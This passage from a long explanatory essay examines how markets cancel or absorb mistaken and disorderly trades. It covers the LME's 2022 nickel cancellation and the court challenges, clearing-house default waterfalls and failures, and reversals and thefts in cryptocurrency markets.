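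This method does not require anyone to judge whether the price was absurd, but it lets the party that gained from the trade refuse to cancel it. The London Metal Exchange (LME) has a similar procedure, in which the exchange contacts the other side on behalf of a trader who has made an error. If the other side declines, that procedure ends. A firm may agree to give up a small windfall, perhaps because it deals with the same people every day and expects to make a mistake of its own eventually, but it is much less likely to give up $400 million.

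### The nickel cancellation

The LME faced a different problem one morning in March 2022, because the people trading nickel had intended to make their trades. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fears about the supply of metals. Several companies held large short positions, meaning they had promised to sell nickel at a fixed price and would lose money if the market price rose. A review commissioned by the LME named only one of them, the Chinese industrial group Tsingshan.

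As the price of nickel rose, the LME's clearing house demanded more margin from traders with short positions. Some bought nickel to close those positions, which pushed the price higher and led to further demands. On 7 March the price rose 69 per cent, and the clearing house called for about $7 billion in margin. Three of its members failed to pay on time.

The price rose much further the next morning, after opening just below $50,000 a tonne. At about 4:49, with the price near $60,000, LME staff suspended the exchange's price bands, which had been rejecting trades too far from the market price. The price peaked at $101,365 at 6:08. Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, had woken at about 5:30. He found no news to explain the rise and soon concluded that the market had become disorderly.

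At 7:24 a colleague circulated an estimate that members would owe an extra $19.75 billion in margin by 9:00. The LME expected at least five members to default, and Chamberlain thought four more were at risk. The exchange suspended nickel trading at 8:15.

That left the question of what to do about the trades already made. At 9:00 Chamberlain met at least 24 other executives online, and in 52 minutes they considered four possibilities:

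| Option | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Let the trades stand and use their prices to calculate margin | The prices came from a disorderly market, so they were not meaningful |
| Let the trades stand but calculate margin from the previous day's price | The clearing house might hold too little money to cover its risks |
| Change the prices of the trades | The parties might never have traded at the new prices |
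| Cancel the trades | Traders who had sold at high prices would lose their profits |

Chamberlain and the head of the clearing house also feared that calculating margin from that morning's prices would make several members default. Chamberlain decided to cancel the trades. Nobody who spoke at the meeting thought it possible to identify when orderly trading had ended, so he went back to the last time he was confident in the market, the previous evening's close. At 12:05 the LME announced that it was cancelling all nickel trades made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

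Elliott, a group of investment funds, had sold nickel at the high prices and put its lost profits at about $456 million. Jane Street, a trading firm, claimed about $15 million. Knight had paid for its own mistake, but the cancellation in London cost traders who had made no mistake their large paper profits.

### What the courts decided

Elliott and Jane Street objected only to the cancellation, not to the suspension. They argued that the LME had listened to members who feared large margin calls but had not consulted the traders who would lose from cancellation. They also blamed the LME for making the price rise worse by suspending its price bands, and said it should at most have cancelled the trades made after the market became disorderly.

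Their case also relied on the second option, calculating margin from the previous day's price. A new estimate, circulated shortly before the 9:00 meeting ended, put the extra margin under this option at only $750 million, which makes the cancellation look less inevitable. But the head of the clearing house thought that members might still default, and that it would be unsafe to let trades stand at $80,000 or more while collecting margin as though nickel cost less than $50,000. He had the final say on margin, so the exchange could not adopt this option without his agreement.

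The High Court ruled for the LME on every ground in November 2023. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 29 January 2025. According to the LME's *Judicial review*, three other groups of investors then dropped their claims.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Court of Appeal finds for London Metal Exchange* sets out the appeal judges' reasons. The power to cancel existed for exceptional cases, and they considered this a once-in-a-generation event. They found that the LME did not have time to consult everyone or investigate why the price had risen, and that it had acted to prevent a "death spiral" in the whole market, not to favour one group of traders. The judges agreed with Elliott that its uncompleted trades counted as possessions under human rights law, but found no unlawful interference because Elliott had acquired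 them under rules that allowed the exchange to cancel them.

The courts judged whether the decision was lawful, and a lawful decision need not be the best one available. The LME and its clearing house are businesses with the same ultimate owner, and a wave of defaults would have directly threatened the clearing house. A reader can accept the courts' finding about the LME's motives and still want someone with less at stake to make such decisions.

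In March 2025 the LME's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, fined the exchange £9.2 million for inadequate controls earlier on the morning of the cancellation, not for the cancellation itself. The junior staff on duty overnight had not been properly trained to recognise a disorderly market, and they suspended the price bands without alerting senior managers.

### How long cancelling stays easy

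The LME could cancel $12 billion of nickel trades with a notice, partly because nobody had yet delivered the metal. Most of the trading that morning was in contracts for delivery in three months. Jane Street's trades had passed through the clearing house, but Elliott's had not. Members could reverse the trades by making new entries in their records.

Cancelling a trade becomes much harder after settlement finality, when the transfer is irrevocable. An official who wants to undo a settled trade needs some way to make the new owner return the shares, and the new owner may already have sold them. When false information about a security's issue has distorted its price for several days, FINRA's rules let officials void the whole series of trades, except those that have reached their settlement date.

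Faster settlement leaves less time to correct mistakes. Trades made during the flash crash, on a Thursday, were due to settle the following Tuesday. A Thursday trade now settles on Friday. That is still enough time for an ordinary complaint, which Nasdaq must resolve by 9:30 on Friday morning, but it leaves little time for slower investigations. If an error distorts a share's price on Monday and Tuesday and somebody discovers it early on Wednesday, Monday's trades have already settled. Under the old timetable, officials could still have voided them.

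Tokenised shares could remove the delay altogether. A tokenised share is an entry on a shared digital ledger, and some systems can exchange it for digital money in a single step, so trading and settlement happen together. Nasdaq told the SEC that investors were increasingly using round-the-clock platforms that offer such assets. In January 2026 the New York Stock Exchange announced it was developing a platform for tokenised securities with instant settlement.

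Instant settlement removes the risk that one side will go bankrupt between agreeing to a trade and completing it. But it also makes the transfer final before anyone can complain. A venue could keep the power to freeze tokens or move them back, or require traders to return them when an official orders it, but either would take more work than deleting an unsettled trade from the records. Nasdaq's present rules give traders more than 20 minutes to report a mistake. With instant settlement, the shares could be resold hundreds of times in 20 minutes.

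## Who absorbs the loss when a trade stands?

When officials let a trade stand, the losing side has to pay. Knight Capital was able to pay in 2012 because investors put new money into the firm within days. A trading firm that finds no such investors may collapse while it still owes money to dozens of others, and its clearing house must then pay them.

### Two contracts in place of one

Suppose a firm called Ash agrees to buy oil futures from a firm called Birch at $80 a barrel. When the trade reaches the clearing house, two new contracts replace it. Birch sells to the clearing house at $80, and the clearing house sells to Ash at $80. If the price of oil changes, the clearing house gains on one contract exactly what it loses on the other. It can lose money on the trade only if Ash or Birch stops paying.

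A clearing house deals directly only with its members, and other traders go through them. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021) explains that a member must pay if one of its clients cannot, so the clearing house has to step in only when the member itself fails.

Margin comes in two forms. A member deposits initial margin when it opens a position, and the clearing house sets the amount to cover a large price move. The clearing house then collects variation margin, often daily, from members whose positions have lost value and passes it to those whose positions have gained. If oil falls from $80 to $77, the clearing house collects $3 a barrel from Ash and pays it to Birch. These payments stop debts from building up. If Ash misses one, it owes only for the latest price move, and the clearing house still holds its initial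 margin.

The clearing house still has its contract with Birch, but nobody is paying on the offsetting contract with Ash. It therefore closes out Ash's position or auctions it to other members. If the price keeps falling, or few members want the position, the sale adds to the loss.

### A default of $100 million

Clearing houses also net members' debts against each other. Suppose that after a day's trading Ash owes Birch $500 million, Birch owes a third firm, Cedar, $450 million, and Cedar owes Ash $400 million.

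| Firm | Must pay ($ million) | Due to receive ($ million) | After netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 500 | 400 | Pays 100 |
| Birch | 450 | 500 | Receives 50 |
| Cedar | 400 | 450 | Receives 50 |

Without a clearing house, the three firms have to make payments totalling $1,350 million. With one, Ash pays in $100 million, and Birch and Cedar receive $50 million each.

Suppose Ash goes bankrupt before paying anything. Without a clearing house, Birch doesn't receive the $500 million it is owed and may be unable to pay Cedar, which still owes Ash's estate $400 million. A court will eventually divide Ash's assets, but Birch and Cedar could fail while they wait. With a clearing house, the shortfall is only $100 million, and Birch and Cedar are paid on time.

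Ash's other creditors may do worse under this arrangement. Cedar's $400 million would otherwise have gone into Ash's estate, where lenders, landlords and staff could have claimed a share. Netting uses all of it to reduce Ash's debt to Birch. In a paper on clearing houses and bankruptcy, Squire accepts that netting redistributes money among creditors but argues that it also speeds up payment, which is valuable in a crisis.

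The clearing house fills the gap by drawing on several funds in a fixed order, called a default waterfall. Suppose Ash had deposited $60 million of margin and put $10 million into the default fund, a pool that every member pays into. The clearing house has set aside $10 million of its own capital, and the other members have $50 million in the pool.

| Source of money | Amount used ($ million) | Still to cover ($ million) |
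|---|---|---|
| Ash's margin | 60 | 40 |
| Ash's contribution to the default fund | 10 | 30 |
| The clearing house's own capital | 10 | 20 |
| Other members' contributions | 20 | 0 |

The other members have $30 million left in the pool and must now top it up. If Ash had owed $150 million, the pool would have run out with $20 million still unpaid. The clearing house could then have demanded more from its members. Under the rules in Nasdaq's *Clearing Operations* (2021), these demands can reach 230 per cent of what a member has already contributed. As a last resort, many clearing houses can tear up contracts, ending them at a price they set themselves.

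The order gives each party a reason to be careful. Ash's own money is used first, then the clearing house's capital, so the clearing house loses money if it has asked for too little margin. But the waterfall only divides the loss and doesn't reduce it. Ash bears $70 million, the clearing house bears $10 million, and the other members, including those that never traded with Ash, bear $20 million.

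### HanMag Securities

A trading algorithm triggered this arrangement in South Korea on 12 December 2013. HanMag Securities, a small broker, traded options on the KOSPI 200 share index. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The country's regulators estimated in the Financial Services Commission's *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014) that algorithms accounted for about 40 per cent of trading in these options.

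HanMag's program needed an interest-rate setting each morning. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*, an employee was supposed to enter the number of days remaining divided by 365, but divided by zero instead. The program had no maximum price for buying or minimum for selling. Soon after the market opened, it sent orders to buy one option at 62.65 points and sell it at 0.51, when traders could buy it at 34.55 and sell it at 32.5.

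The program made 39,000 losing trades in 143 seconds, according to PostTrade 360's *This Korean member default in 2013 is still a cautionary tale* (2025). The trades cost HanMag 46.2 billion won, or more than $40 million. That was more than twice the firm's equity, which the Financial Times' *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* (2014) put at 20 billion won.

HanMag asked the Korea Exchange to hold back the payments. The exchange refused, and the next day it paid the winning traders from the members' shared fund. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that every member of the derivatives market lost part of its contribution, while the exchange paid nothing. The order in which funds covered the loss had therefore skipped the clearing house's own contribution, which gives it a reason to be careful. *CCP failures* (2018), from the Bank for International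 Settlements, reports that the surviving members absorbed more than $40 million by refilling the fund.

Most of the firms that had profited returned the money to HanMag, but the hedge fund Cassia Capital kept its gain of about 36 billion won. The Korea Deposit Insurance Corporation, which managed the bankrupt broker's estate, sued Cassia for 10 billion won. Under Korean law, a grossly negligent party cannot cancel a mistaken contract unless the other side knew of the mistake and exploited it. To show that Cassia had done so, the corporation cited about 100 orders that the fund had placed at prices where a trade was hardly plausible. The courts rejected the claim, noting that Cassia had entered many of its orders before the market opened and had traded the same way before and after that day. The Supreme Court upheld their decision in April 2023.

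On the same day, the exchange won its claim against the estate for 41.1 billion won, the amount it had paid out minus HanMag's contribution to the fund. Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reports that the estate had 3.4 billion won to distribute when the bankruptcy closed. All of it went to the exchange, which recovered about 8 per cent of its claim. Creditors owed another 2.4 billion won, including staff with unpaid wages, got nothing.

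Korea then made such trades easier to undo. Yoon (2015) reported that the exchange had adopted a relief scheme in 2014 for large mistakes in derivatives trading and planned to extend it to shares.

### Nasdaq Clearing

Five years later, a losing bet on electricity prices, rather than a faulty program, caused a larger default. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader and member of Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden, had bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018 they moved sharply apart after new weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reports in *Deconstructing default* that the gap widened by 17 times the recent average.

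Aas could not pay the resulting margin call in full, and Nasdaq declared a default the next morning. It then auctioned the position among four other members. BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) reports that the winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had provided. The clearing house paid the first €7 million. The other €107 million came from a €166 million default fund that the remaining members had built up.

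Those members refilled the fund within a week. The Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power* reports that any who missed the deadline would have been in default themselves. So a power company that had never dealt with Aas could face a sudden bill for the failed bet.

The members eventually got most of the money back. In *Update on Commodities Member Default* (2018), Nasdaq announced that Aas had agreed to sell personal assets for their benefit. Nasdaq also set up a voluntary relief programme for them. By September 2021, it expected the two sources together to cover about 80 per cent of the initial loss and had already paid out most of that. Nasdaq gave only a combined figure, so the share that came from Aas is unclear.

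The collateral had run out partly because Nasdaq halved the margin on these positions, assuming the two electricity prices would keep moving together. It also charged Aas nothing extra for holding a large part of a small and shrinking market. BIS contrasts this with the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, when a London clearing house unwound Lehman trades with a face value of $9 trillion using about a third of the margin it held. Lehman's positions were fairly balanced and belonged to a much larger market, so the clearing house could reduce the risk and find buyers. The danger to a clearing house depends less on the size of a failed member than on whether anyone will take over its trades.

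Sweden's financial regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor for failings that included insufficient margin calls. Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine* records that an appeal court reduced the fine to 250 million, which became final in 2023. However, Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had not established any causal link between an error in Nasdaq's margin calculation and the losses from the 2018 default.

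### When the clearing house fails

A clearing house can also run out of money. BIS counted only three failures in the 50 years to 2018. In all three, the price of a future had risen a long way and then fallen quickly, a few traders or brokers held very large positions, and the clearing house had no default fund shared among its members.

The Paris failure began when sugar prices, which had risen sixfold in the year to November 1974, started to collapse. One broker, Nataf, held 56 per cent of all open positions on behalf of about 600 small investors. By 25 November it had missed its margin payments, but the clearing house let it keep registering trades until 2 December. Trading halts made the situation worse. The market closed for the day whenever the price had fallen by a set amount, which happened seven times in less than two weeks. Many investors had already given orders to sell, and they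 stopped paying margin when the halts prevented those sales.

The clearing house then persuaded the French commerce minister to close the market. Under its rules, if exceptional circumstances stopped trading, it could settle contracts at the average price of the previous 20 trading days. That price was high enough to wipe out Nataf's default, at the expense of the traders who had correctly bet on a fall. These traders offered instead to take over Nataf's position at the last market price, which would have cost the clearing house less than a third of its capital, but it refused. In June 1975 a court ruled the closure unlawful, and the clearing house never reopened. The nickel cancellation in London also took profits from the winning side when defaults threatened a clearing house, but the courts upheld it.

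Bignon and Vuillemey's *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (2020) traces the Paris default to poor risk management. As the Reserve Bank of Australia summarises their argument, a clearing house with little capital has a reason to delay, because it loses nothing if the price recovers and can lose no more than its capital if the price keeps falling.

In Kuala Lumpur, one trader, Loo Cheng Ghee, had promised to sell far more palm oil than he could deliver. The clearing house asked his broker to restrict his trading, so he spread it among five other brokers. All six defaulted on 13 and 14 March 1984 (BIS dates the failure to 1983). Members of the exchange's board reportedly held palm oil positions themselves and felt too conflicted to act sooner. Trading resumed after a week, but a year later volumes were still down more than 95 per cent.

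Hong Kong's failure came in the worldwide crash of October 1987. On the 19th, the city's share index fell by about 11 per cent, while initial margin covered a fall of only about 8 per cent. After Wall Street crashed that night, Hong Kong's exchanges closed for the rest of the week, but the debts from earlier trades remained. Nearly 30 per cent of the margin due went unpaid, and the company guaranteeing the trades did not have enough money to cover it.

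Cancelling the futures contracts could have made matters worse. Many traders had sold futures and bought the underlying shares so that gains on one would offset losses on the other. Without the futures, they would have had to sell the shares into a falling market. The government, the guarantor's shareholders and members of the exchange put together HK$2 billion to meet the guarantee, though BIS mentions only a government injection of HK$1 billion. The index fell 33 per cent on 26 October, the day trading resumed. The guarantor used up the rescue money, but the exchange stayed open. Cox, in *Central counterparties in crisis*, calls this the only known successful rescue of its kind.

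International standards now expect a default fund large enough to cover the failure of the largest member, or in some cases the largest two. The Reserve Bank of Australia believes such reforms have largely dealt with the causes of the three failures. It also counts extra margin for members with concentrated positions as one of the improvements, but Nasdaq did not require this margin from Aas in 2018.

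### The bank behind the clearing house

Chicago's clearing houses survived the 1987 crash with help. According to Carlson's *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007), margin calls at CME's clearing house reached about ten times their normal size. Members had to pay before trading began on 20 October, and they borrowed more from four banks that handled CME's payments than those banks' usual lending limits allowed. Many members were branches of Wall Street firms and planned to repay these loans with money from New York banks, so the clearing house depended on lenders in both cities.

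The clearing house also collected from the losers well before it paid the winners, which left traders short of cash. By noon on the 20th, two members had still not received their money. Rumours spread that CME could not pay, and some investors stopped trading there.

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had announced before the market opened that it was ready to supply cash to the financial system. Its officials also phoned senior bankers and urged them to keep lending. Citicorp's chairman said that after a call from the president of the New York Fed, the bank's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with a normal level of between $200 million and $400 million. CME's members had made their payments in full by the time the market opened. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash* (Nygaard, 2019) reports that the Fed also intervened directly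 to allow the rescue of the largest options clearing firm in Chicago.

Bernanke (1990), in *Clearing and Settlement during the Crash*, concluded that the Fed played a vital role in protecting the clearing system. Nobody can know how much the banks would have lent without the Fed's calls. The SEC found that the banks had generally followed their existing lending procedures, so they might have lent some of the money anyway. But a bank that doubts whether others will lend has good reason to hold back, and the Fed's promise reduced that doubt.

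A central bank can make such a promise because it issues the currency and cannot run out of it, but it normally lends the money and expects it back. A loan helps a firm that owns plenty of shares but is short of cash for a few days. It would not have saved HanMag, which had lost more than it owned. In Hong Kong, the rescuers had to supply money that they might never get back.

In the speech *Clearinghouses, Financial Stability, and Financial Reform*, Bernanke (2011), by then chairman of the Fed, explained that a new American law could give major clearing houses access to emergency central-bank credit if private sources ran out. He also warned that clearing houses might then take less care to arrange private credit in advance. The margin and the default funds therefore have a state behind them that can lend its own currency and whose courts can decide who owes what.

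### Losses that nobody makes good

A clearing house guarantees that a seller will receive the agreed price, even if that price is terrible. If an investor sold $40 shares at $16.40 during the flash crash and the trade stood, the investor received $16.40 a share in full and on time, but no fund covered the $23.60 difference.

The total loss on such trades that afternoon was modest by the market's standards. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that about 2 billion shares, worth $56 billion, changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. If every share had sold for exactly 10 per cent less than at 2:40, the sellers would have received about $6 billion less, and the buyers would have gained the same amount.

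When a firm fails, it causes losses that are nobody's gain. HanMag's employees lost their jobs and its working business disappeared, but neither loss added to Cassia's profit. A clearing house also cannot order investors to trust a market again. After the flash crash, Schapiro said brokers had told the SEC that their individual customers were pulling back from shares, as InvestmentNews' *SEC may crack down on high-frequency traders* reported.

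### The trillion dollars of 6 May 2010

Accounts of the flash crash often give a much larger figure, which is the brief fall in market value and not money that anybody paid. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put that fall at $1 trillion, and InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?* put it at $862 billion.

A company's market value is the latest price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. If a company has 100 million shares and the last one sold for $40, its market value is $4 billion. Suppose an investor then sells 1,000 shares at $36. The market value falls by $400 million to $3.6 billion, but only $36,000 has changed hands, and the seller has received $4,000 less than the shares would have brought a moment earlier. If the next trade is at $40, the market value returns to $4 billion, and the shareholders who didn't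 trade are back where they started.

The same thing happened across the whole market on 6 May. Most of the sudden fall reversed within minutes, though the day's earlier decline, over Greek debt, did not reverse in the same way. The companies owned the same factories and employed the same people throughout. The trillion dollars was a fall in the market value of shares, so it is not comparable to the cost of rebuilding a bombed city.

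A temporary fall in market value can do lasting harm to investors who are forced to sell. An investor who has borrowed against shares may face a margin call when their price drops. If the investor cannot pay, the broker may sell the shares at the low price, and the investor will no longer own them when the price recovers.

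## What happens in markets without these protections?

Cryptocurrencies and national currencies trade mostly without the backstops that protect American shares. No rule halts trading on every venue at once, and no official has the power to void trades on all of them. These markets have accidents too, so they offer a test of how much the backstops matter. The test is rough because cryptocurrency prices swing widely even on ordinary days and theft is much more common there than on a stock exchange.

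How much anyone can reverse afterwards depends largely on who controls the record of ownership. A single firm controls the record at a cryptocurrency exchange, thousands of computers keep it jointly on a public blockchain, and each bank in the currency market keeps its own.

### One firm keeps the record

A customer who leaves bitcoin at an exchange usually owns a claim on the firm. The exchange holds the coins in a pool and records in its own books how many it owes each person. When two customers trade, the exchange changes the numbers in their accounts, and it could reverse the trade by changing them back.

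Kraken, a large American exchange, declined to reverse trades after bitcoin's price crashed in its Canadian-dollar markets. *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades* (Cole, 2026) reports that heavy selling began in those markets on Friday 20 November 2026. About twelve hours later, bitcoin fell to 24,250 Canadian dollars (roughly US$16,900), about 71 per cent below its price elsewhere.

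Anyone with Canadian dollars at Kraken could have bought bitcoin there and sold it on another exchange for more than three times as much. Such buying normally keeps prices on different exchanges close. But it was about 3 a.m. on a Saturday in Toronto, which may explain why so few people had money ready at Kraken.

The sums were small. Cole cites an analysis of Kraken's records that found 122 trades, totaling 10.69 bitcoin, at prices below the equivalent of $20,000 per bitcoin. If bitcoin was worth about $58,000 elsewhere, the sellers lost between $400,000 and $440,000. That money simply moved from sellers to buyers, so Kraken could have reimbursed the sellers.

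Kraken said its platform had processed the orders correctly and that it had found no sign of a breach, so the trades would stand. It has not confirmed a cause, though some traders suspect that automated trading made the fall worse. An American stock exchange could have cancelled trades at prices so far from the rest of the market, but Kraken's customers could appeal only to Kraken.

The South Korean exchange Bithumb used its control of the books on 6 February 2026, after making a mistake. It had meant to give away cash prizes totalling 620,000 won, a few hundred dollars, but an employee entered the prizes in bitcoin instead of won. Bithumb credited customers with 620,000 bitcoin, worth about $40 billion. It held fewer than 50,000 bitcoin, so most of these coins did not exist.

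Bithumb could therefore delete them. It said it had reversed 618,212 of the 620,000 (99.7 per cent) on the same day. Customers had already sold the other 1,788, which pushed the price on Bithumb about 17 per cent below the price elsewhere.

Bithumb could not resolve the sale of those 1,788 coins by deleting an entry, because other customers had paid for them in good faith. It had to find real bitcoin to honour the purchases, then recover the proceeds from the sellers. A firm can reverse almost any transaction that stays within records it controls, but once customers had moved the money to a bank, Bithumb needed their agreement or a court order.

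### Nobody controls the record alone

Ethereum is a public blockchain whose currency is called ether. Thousands of computers hold copies of its ledger and follow the same rules for adding transactions in batches called blocks. No single operator can alter an old entry, but if enough operators install software with different rules, they can continue from a changed version of the ledger, which is called a hard fork. Anyone who disagrees can continue with the old version.

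Ethereum's users made such a change in 2016. A fund called The DAO, managed by a program on the blockchain, had raised about $150 million in ether from thousands of investors. The program paid out each withdrawal before reducing the investor's recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly, taking about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million.

Under the fund's rules, the ether went into an account where nobody could spend it for several weeks, which gave people time to argue. In a poll, 87 per cent of the votes favoured taking the ether back, though the voters held only about 5 per cent of all ether. On 20 July most of the network adopted software that moved the ether to a new account, from which investors could claim refunds.

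The change affected only the fund's balances and left every other payment made since June in place, though people often describe it as rewinding Ethereum. It didn't require the attacker's agreement, because a coin is useful only if other people accept it, and most users now followed a ledger on which the attacker no longer had the coins. A minority believed that nobody should rewrite the record for any reason. They kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic, and the attacker still had the coins there.

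The next big test came on 21 February 2025, when thieves stole about 400,000 ether, worth about $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the software that Bybit's managers used to approve transfers, so the managers signed what looked like a routine transaction and gave away control of the account. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

Some well-known industry figures, including Arthur Hayes, co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, called for Ethereum to rewind its ledger. Tim Beiko, who coordinated much of Ethereum's development, explained that this was impractical because Bybit's thieves could move the money at once, whereas the DAO's attacker had been unable to spend it for weeks. The blockchain also had no faulty program to correct, since the transfer was valid under Ethereum's rules. Far more business depended on the ledger than in 2016.

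Suppose that an hour after the theft, a woman who has nothing to do with it sells 10 ether to an exchange for $20,000 and withdraws the dollars to her bank. If the network discards every block since the theft, she gets her ether back. The bank's records don't change, so she keeps the dollars too, and the exchange has lost $20,000. A rewind would have caused a great many losses like this.

Fewer users had a reason to accept the harm from a reversal in Bybit's case than in the DAO's. The DAO had held about 14 per cent of all ether, so its failure threatened much of the community. Bybit lost about 0.3 per cent, and the loss fell on one company. Within days Bybit had borrowed and bought enough ether to replace the loss, and customers could still withdraw their money. The two cases suggest that a crowd will agree to a reversal when many of its members share the loss, the money is still in one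 place, and few bystanders will suffer, none of which was true for Bybit.

Participants in smaller networks can reach agreement more easily. *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026) describes a true rewind on Cronos, a blockchain backed by the exchange Crypto.com. On 30 August 2026, an attacker pushed the price of a thinly traded token up about a hundredfold within minutes. The attacker then used the token as collateral to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, the network's largest lending service, and had no reason to repay.

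The operators stopped the blockchain and restarted it from the last block before the attack, discarding 10,961 blocks, or an hour and 54 minutes of history. This reversed about $111.2 million of the borrowing but also erased everyone else's transactions from that period. The remaining $9.19 million had already gone to other blockchains, which Cronos's operators didn't control. As Daodu points out, Bitcoin and Ethereum have no mathematical protection against such a reversal. They resist it because getting thousands of independent operators to agree is practically impossible. Cronos's operators could agree to rewrite its history, which is also why its users have to trust them.

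A narrower repair, closer to the one in 2016, was being prepared on the Polygon blockchain at the start of December 2026. EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026) reports a plan to recover Polygon's own currency from five blocked addresses linked to security incidents, with a target date of 10 December. Blocking the addresses first keeps the money in place while people decide what to do, as the waiting period did for The DAO.

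### Recovering money from a state

One of those five addresses is linked to the late October 2026 theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was the biggest cryptocurrency theft on record. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) put the loss at $6.3 billion, taken within minutes. The FBI blamed the group that had robbed Bybit.

Nobody could reverse the theft, so investigators tried to stop the thieves from spending the money. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports that the FBI published a list of addresses and urged exchanges and the operators of blockchain computers to block transactions linked to them. The thieves were converting most of the money into ether. The issuers of some digital dollars can freeze them, but ether has no issuer that could do this.

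Even so, the US Department of Justice announced on 23 November that the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion, nearly half of the total (*United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). It also began a court action to take ownership of $1.1 billion. By comparison, Bybit's chief executive said two months after the 2025 theft that only about 4 per cent of the money had been frozen.

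This case is useful because the thief was a state, North Korea, which no American court could order to return anything. But the coins passed through businesses that were willing, or legally bound, to cooperate, and a public ledger let investigators follow them. The recovery depended on the stolen property being a transferable asset that needed other people to accept it. Freezing funds also does not return them to their owners. Over half of the money was still missing, and Binance promised to reimburse its customers in full without waiting for it. Binance said it had enough of the same currencies in reserve to cover 90 per cent of the loss.

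### Sterling on 7 October 2016

In the market for national currencies, banks and other dealers quote prices to customers and to one another on many platforms, so nobody can halt trading in the pound everywhere. Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9 per cent against the dollar, a very large move for a major currency. The Independent reported that it fell from $1.26 the day before to a low of $1.15, then recovered to $1.24.

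Even the lowest price the pound reached in the flash crash is uncertain. Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* gives it as $1.06 or $1.12, depending on the data provider. Without an agreed market price, an official could not have applied a rule cancelling every trade more than 10 per cent away from it.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) investigated with the Bank of England. BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) found that several causes acted together. One was the time of day, when dealers in London were asleep and few others specialised in sterling. Another was mechanical selling, in which a falling price triggered more sales. BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) mentions stop-loss orders and sales by traders who had to hedge options by selling pounds to offset the growing risk on contracts they already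 held.

In his speech *Market Functioning* (Salmon, 2017), Chris Salmon, who ran the Bank of England's markets division, said that both people and programs had stopped offering to buy. He said the whole event took less time than buying his morning coffee.

One venue, CME, had a working circuit breaker, which paused trading in sterling futures during the fall, but dealers could keep trading the currency itself. Many of them use the futures price to guide their own prices, so the pause may have made some less willing to quote. This resembles the argument over the New York Stock Exchange's slow-downs in 2010.

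Sterling then regained most of what it had lost without anyone ordering a general halt. Reporting on the BIS study, the BBC's *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says* said traders had suffered no significant losses. That seems right for the big banks, but the rebound did not reverse everyone's losses. BSI Economics' *Analysis of the flash crash that hit the British pound* reports that some traders lost heavily and that the retailer Sports Direct lost £15 million, about 5 per cent of its net profit.

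### The liquidations of October 2025

The largest episode in a market without a conventional clearing house began on Friday 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded above $120,000 that day, fell to around $105,000. Some smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes.

Much of the damage occurred in perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date that let traders bet on a coin's price. Suppose a trader deposits $10,000 of margin and buys a contract on one bitcoin at $100,000. If the price falls to $90,000, the deposit is gone. An ordinary clearing house would ask for more margin and allow some time to pay. A cryptocurrency exchange usually closes the position automatically shortly before the deposit runs out, which traders call liquidation. As with stop-loss orders, each closing sale can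 lower the price enough to trigger another.

CoinGlass, a data firm, counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. The true total was probably higher, because some exchanges do not report every liquidation. The figure measures the size of the positions, not the money lost. If traders had deposited a tenth of the value of their positions, they would have lost $1.9 billion of deposits on $19 billion of positions.

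When prices fall fast, the exchange may be unable to close a position in time. If the price drops straight to $85,000, the trader in the example loses $15,000 after depositing only $10,000. Most exchanges keep an insurance fund to cover such shortfalls. If the fund is too small, they also close out winning positions, a practice called auto-deleveraging.

Suppose another trader has bet on a fall from $100,000 and is now $15,000 ahead. The exchange has only the loser's $10,000 to pay with, so it closes both positions at $90,000:

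| | At the market price of $85,000 | After closing both at $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing trader | Owes $15,000 but has $10,000 | Loses $10,000 |
| Winning trader | Is due $15,000 | Receives $10,000 |
| Shortfall for the exchange | $5,000 | None |

Exchanges typically start with the traders who have the largest profits relative to their deposits. Several exchanges did this on 10 October, including Hyperliquid, which runs on its own blockchain. The method keeps the exchange solvent without outside help, but it makes the winning traders cover the shortfall. In a clearing house's waterfall, those traders would usually be among the last to lose money.

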